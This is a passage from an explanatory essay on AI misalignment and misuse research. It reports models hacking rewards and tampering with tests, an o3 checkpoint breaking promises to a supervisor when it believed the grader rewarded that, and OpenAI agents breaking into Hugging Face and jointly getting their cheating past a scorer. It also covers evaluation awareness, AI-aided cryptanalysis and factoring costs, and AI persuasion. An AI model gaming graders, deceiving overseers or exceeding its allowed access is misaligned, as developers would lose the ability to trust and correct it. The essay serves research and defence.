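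Later work extended this to *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, broad misalignment also appeared in open models such as Olmo-7b when they learned to hack their rewards. Describing the hacks in the prompt produced more egregious examples of misalignment, while training the model on documents about the hacks produced a higher overall rate of misalignment in some runs.

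Developers can partly reduce the effect by telling the model during training that the hack is allowed, much as the security class was a legitimate reason for the insecure code. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Good behaviour can also spread. When OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training, the model improved on dozens of separate tests of behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, even when the beneficial examples all came from one field.

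A system could be poor at solving unfamiliar problems and still carry a disposition learned in programming training into medical advice, because adopting a familiar manner in a new conversation is much easier than working out unknown rules. This matters especially for skill-heavy systems, which gain new skills only when developers retrain them. A company that adds a narrow skill every month would have to recheck the model's behaviour in every field, including those the new training did not cover.

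### Working for the grader

A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from before any safety work, was asked for a random odd number. Stray data beside the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, picked out this example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A *grader* automatically scores a model's output, and *reward-seeking* is the tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), who also worked on the study, explains how this differs from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A program that collects points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles is hacking its reward, but it has no concept of reward. A model that does the right thing for a poor reason, deciding against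 cheating because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward without hacking it.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that serves the grader and a model that serves its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model in a prompt that the two disagree doesn't work well either, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed:

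1. They wrote articles, papers and textbook passages that presented an invented fact as true. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while OpenAI's leadership wants ordinary loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used list comprehensions.

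In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, they define the measure as

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's output has feature $f$, $G$ is what the model believes the grader prefers, $D$ is what it believes the other party prefers, and $\neg f$ is the opposite feature. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the documents had simply put list comprehensions on the model's mind, both rates would have risen together and the gap would be about zero.

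The researchers applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of one training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. So the models had become more sensitive to the grader specifically, not just to authority.

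The most worrying result concerned honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task (percent) | Believes the grader rewards honesty (percent) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
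| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task. It kept its promise reliably only when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The 16-point figure for the early version should be interpreted cautiously, because both sets of documents made that version much more honest, probably by drawing its attention to honesty.

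To check the method, the researchers trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second reward-hacking model.

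In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. OpenAI may have used much more of this training on o3, or Olmo 3 may be less able to think about graders. Either way, reinforcement learning does not seem to produce reward-seeking automatically.

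A reward-seeking model is competent and predictable as long as a good grader is checking its work. Without a grader, or with one that is easy to fool, nothing keeps the model's behaviour in line with what its developers want. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August report with Redwood Research, summarised by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a long joint effort by the agents to get their cheating past the scorer.

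### Why varied training may make this worse

More varied training fixed the problem in CoinRun, but it may contribute to reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

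Biologists have long used a similar idea, the Price equation, to describe evolution, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests it on small language models. In its simplest form,

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $s$ says whether an attempt at a task has the trait, $\bar{s}$ is the share of attempts that have it, $w$ is how strongly training reinforces an attempt, and $\bar{w}$ is the average of $w$. (The full equation has a further term for changes that do not come from selection.) Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of attempts. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, the others earn 0.5, and training reinforces each attempt in proportion to its reward. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.016, and the average reward is 0.52. After one round, the share rises by about 3 points to 23 percent.

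In one simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but the trait still spread because it tended to accompany good actions. This explains the word "hitchhiking" in the title. A developer may therefore reinforce a trait that contributes nothing to the model's performance.

Variety in training environments affects how common each strategy becomes by changing the number of rounds in which it is useful. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that works in it by 1.01. If all the rounds use one environment, a trick specific to that environment grows about 21,000-fold, and so does reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what the grader wants. If reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as common as the trick, it stays that way. If the rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each with its own trick,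 each trick is useful in only 10 rounds and grows by about 10 percent. Reward-seeking still grows about 21,000-fold and ends up about 19 times as common as any one trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training, no matter how rare it is at the start.

Honestly trying to do what the user asked also works in many environments, so varied training should favour it over tricks that work in only a few. Whether training produces an honest model or a reward-seeker then depends on how common each strategy is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developers did not want. The CoinRun agent learned the right goal when the coin was placed at random, because "go right" stopped earning rewards. Adding more environments of the same sort can't separate a reward-seeker from an honest model in this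 way if the reward-seeker correctly judges what its graders will reward, because it will always score at least as well as the honest model. Better graders would help by reducing the number of cases where what earns reward differs from what the developers want.

Training a skill-heavy system on many different environments is an obvious way to make it better at new problems, but if the hypothesis is right, it could also make the system care more about its graders. The system might then have a motive to deceive its overseers, without the weak learning that was supposed to keep it safe.

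### Applying these results to stronger systems

Instilling beliefs is a good way to establish causes. Two copies of a model start out identical and read opposite documents, so a large difference in how often they break promises must come from what they read. The experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary model breaks promises to please a grader, because the researchers deliberately trained the beliefs in and chose a situation in which honesty and the task conflict. They also tested versions of o3 that had no safety training and that no customer ever used. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. Those two models might act very differently once nobody could retrain them.

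Experiments on small models can show that a failure is possible and what makes it more or less likely, because researchers can train dozens of agents and change one thing at a time. This is how they found that randomizing the coin's position in 2 percent of levels made a large difference. But failure rates in small models are a poor guide to rates in larger ones, and even the direction of a trend may not hold. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but seemingly less consistent on hard ones.

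Another problem is that stronger models notice when they are being tested. When the researchers wrote a prompt in which a grader and a user wanted different things, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version was roughly twice as likely to mention that it might be in a test. The same post cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute in which this awareness made models look safer than they were. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour, and the difference probably grows as models improve.

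For this reason, Højmark and colleagues want developers to look for reward-seeking at intermediate stages of training as well as after deployment. Outsiders can rarely do this because most companies release only the finished model. OpenAI gave Apollo access to the o3 versions for the study, and Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose earlier versions anyone can download.

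## Misuse: trials, demonstrations and safety thresholds

A model with no harmful goals can still help a person who has them, and that person can do some of the adapting to new problems. A system with vast skill but weak learning should therefore be most useful to unskilled people who want to use known harmful methods, and much less useful to experts who want to devise new ones.

This hypothesis could be wrong in two ways. Unskilled users may not know enough to adapt the methods, which seems to have been a problem in a large biology trial. Or a large store of known methods may be enough to produce new attacks, as has happened in cryptography.

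### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do the physical laboratory work. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

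The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the laboratory work.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people (5.2 percent) did so with the models, and five (6.6 percent) did so without them. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

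The result is this uncertain because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with models and 18.8 percent without. At the observed rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

People with models did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that using models multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance.

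The chat records show that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in a DNA assembly task, which may explain why they did not help more. People with models sent in their first orders for materials sooner, but those orders were right about as often as everyone else's. A trained biologist might have noticed the mistakes, but a beginner whose experiment fails can't easily tell whether the instructions were wrong or their own technique was poor.

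Users can therefore make up for a system's weak adaptation only if they already know a fair amount. A skill-heavy system might help someone with a year or two of training more than it helps a complete beginner. The trial could not test this because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Some of the laboratory skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show what the hands are doing.

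The trial probably understates how much a skill-heavy system would help. Such a system would rarely get a DNA sequence wrong, because that mistake is a failure of existing skill. The models are also old, and even GPT-5 was available to participants only in the last two weeks. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a criminal would have to find or build. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

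### A new attack made from old tools

A *digital signature scheme* lets a computer check that a message came from the owner of a secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview weakened HAWK in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

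HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, which reduced the expected number of steps to break the smallest version of HAWK from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million.

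The attack remains impractical against larger keys. But HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the intended security, and the main reason to use HAWK was its efficiency. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The researcher mostly advised on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas, while a team of AI agents did the mathematics. One agent rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

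In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer finds no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, which "simply extends a bunch of tools that were lying around". One would expect this from a skill-heavy system. But the attack was new to HAWK's designers and to everyone who had reviewed the scheme, so it was still a modest invention. The person who directed the work had no specialist training.

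Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The attack works only on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and it requires the victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, so it has no practical use. At first the model made no serious attempt, on the grounds that AES was too well studied to have an easy weakness left. A researcher told it several times to look for something worth publishing, and three days later it produced the main idea. The researcher contributed some software and persistent prompting, but no expertise in ciphers.

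Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. Such checking slows honest research, but it would hardly slow a criminal who had a practical attack, because they could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret key.

### The factoring records

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied together to make a key. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit public challenge number. That record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit one. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit one and published the two primes on a page titled *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

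Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported at first that Lu seemed to have used no AI, but Ivezic credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 years of processor time, equivalent to about 1,100 processors working at once. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) also describes the work as coordinating computing capacity, with no new algorithm.

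It is possible to estimate how far this approach could go. The best published method for ordinary computers, the *number field sieve*, takes roughly

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}\,(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right)$$

steps to factor a large number $N$. Using Weis's run to set the scale, and ignoring smaller terms and the need for more memory, the formula gives these costs:

| Length of key (bits) | Work compared with 896 bits | Processor-years |
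| --- | --- | --- |
| 829 | 0.15 | 5 |
| 896 | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

A company with 10,000 graphics processors could break a 1,024-bit key in about a month. This is consistent with Weis's warning, reported by Ivezic, that such keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large data centres. The normal minimum today is about 2,000 bits, and 100,000 processors would need about ten million years to break a 2,048-bit key.

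Skilled engineering with a known method can therefore threaten systems that were already close to breaking, such as old equipment with 1,024-bit keys. Keys of 2,048 bits are far beyond its reach, and breaking them would take a large quantum computer or a new mathematical idea.

### Signs of new mathematics

AI systems may already have produced ideas of that kind. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US security agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption immediately. The companies are keeping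 their methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the models combined known tools or found something new.

Another of Anthropic's results looks more clearly new. It is an attack on the kind of lattice problem that underlies the main new cryptographic standards designed to resist quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that for some of these problems the attack would take about $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps on a quantum computer, where $n$ measures the size of the lattice's components. The number of steps grows with $n$ much more slowly than experts had believed it would. At the sizes in use, however, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ operations, which is far too many to be practical.

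These results are evidence that AI can meaningfully help experts devise new attacks. They are weaker evidence about systems with vast skill but weak learning, because the leading models of late 2026 also adapt well to some unfamiliar problems. The HAWK result is better evidence about such systems, because well-known tools were apparently enough for that attack.

### Persuasion by volume

Persuasion is an old skill, and the text that models train on contains many examples of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their mind, and then rated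 their agreement again.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement.

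The AI systems appear to have won mainly because they wrote faster and at greater length. They answered almost at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and length, they only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

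This fits the original hypothesis well. The AI systems used a common debating method, giving people many reasons, but they had more reasons to draw on and could deliver them faster. They were also better at raising money. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence over a neutral conversation, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity.

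*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday purposes. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Support shifted by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a margin of error that included zero. In another group, a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study shifted support by 21 points.

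Fewer opportunities to make the case explain part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. But opportunity can't explain all of the difference, because people whose conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more often and were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also weak because they were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

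Both studies indicate that a long, open conversation with an AI system can change people's minds, at least for a while. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, an average effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. A malicious user's influence therefore depends on whether they can get people into such a conversation. A fraudster who befriends people online often can, and the effect needs to last only until the victim sends the money. This is usually not possible for a company that wants to shift an election without its customers noticing. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, and a more forceful one might persuade more people, though more would probably notice it.

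Neither study tested a campaign in which the AI system learns from its failures over several months. A skill-heavy system would be bad at that, but the people running the campaign could read the results each week and rewrite the system's instructions.

### How safety frameworks separate known from novel weapons

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out in advance which abilities call for stronger protection. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. The higher one covers help with novel weapons, including help for groups that already have experts.

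The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar division. A model has "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development.

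Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's September 2026 system card. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. By these assessments, the models resemble the skill-heavy system in the hypothesis, with enough stored knowledge to help a novice but not enough inventiveness to help an expert make something new.

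The thresholds combine two separate questions, which are how skilled the user is and how new the method is. Cases from cryptography fall into the combinations that the thresholds leave out:

| | Known method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User without specialist training | the lower thresholds | the HAWK attack |
| Expert user | the factoring records | the higher thresholds |

Lu belongs in the bottom row because he had experience with large factoring problems, including a 2019 find that made a public leaderboard. The researcher on the HAWK project was highly educated, so "without specialist training" here means only that lattices were not their field. Even so, a framework that pairs novices with known methods and experts with new ones could miss both cases.

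### Whether the line survives recombination

The easier it is to test new combinations of known techniques, the less an attacker is limited to known methods. Suppose a model can suggest 1,000 untried combinations, and one of them works. If each test is a program that runs in ten seconds, an attacker will find the one that works in less than three hours. Trying them all would take about 19 years if each test took a week of laboratory work, and the work would be expensive, dangerous to the people doing it and hard to hide.

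In software and cryptography, a system that knows enough existing methods can gradually produce new ones, so the line between known and new methods gives little protection. It probably gives more protection in biology, because testing there is much slower. That would change if computer simulations became accurate enough to replace most experiments. Developers should therefore track how accurate those simulations are, as well as how inventive their models seem.

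It may be better to define "novel" relative to existing defences, since new weapons are worrying mainly because nobody has prepared for them. By that definition, the attack on HAWK was fully novel, even if its parts were familiar. A framework could include a test of whether a model helps people get past current defences. This is harder to measure, because defences differ between countries and change over time, and governments keep some of them secret. A company would therefore need outside help to apply the test.

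### What defenders can do in time

If a system mostly uses methods that are already known, defenders can use the same system to look for weaknesses first. For example, Anthropic found the flaw in HAWK and told the designers before anybody relied on the scheme. Velez and colleagues suggest something similar for covert persuasion. Because the persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, auditors could send the same questions to a public chatbot every week and look for changes. Auditors could not do this with a program that a fraudster runs privately.

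Once someone finds a weakness, defenders have to repair every system that has it, while an attacker needs only one that they missed. If a flaw affects a million machines and their owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable ones every two months, 125,000 are still vulnerable after six months.

Six months matters because of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cybersecurity. A company can monitor the users of a closed model and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards against attacks on widely used cryptography. Nobody can monitor or block people who run a model on their own computers, and they can train away its refusals. Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly give defenders time to make repairs.

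Some damage also cannot be undone. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA warns adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Changing a hospital's encryption in 2027 would not protect patient records that someone copied in 2026. For new data, CIRG recommends using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and building systems so that operators can quickly replace a scheme that fails.

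Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If the lag of six to seven months also applies to cryptography, open-weight models could begin to find the same undisclosed weaknesses around then. Open-weight models may take somewhat longer, because the models that found the weaknesses were unreleased and probably ahead of the public ones. But most organisations will also take longer to change their encryption than two AI companies that knew about the problem first.
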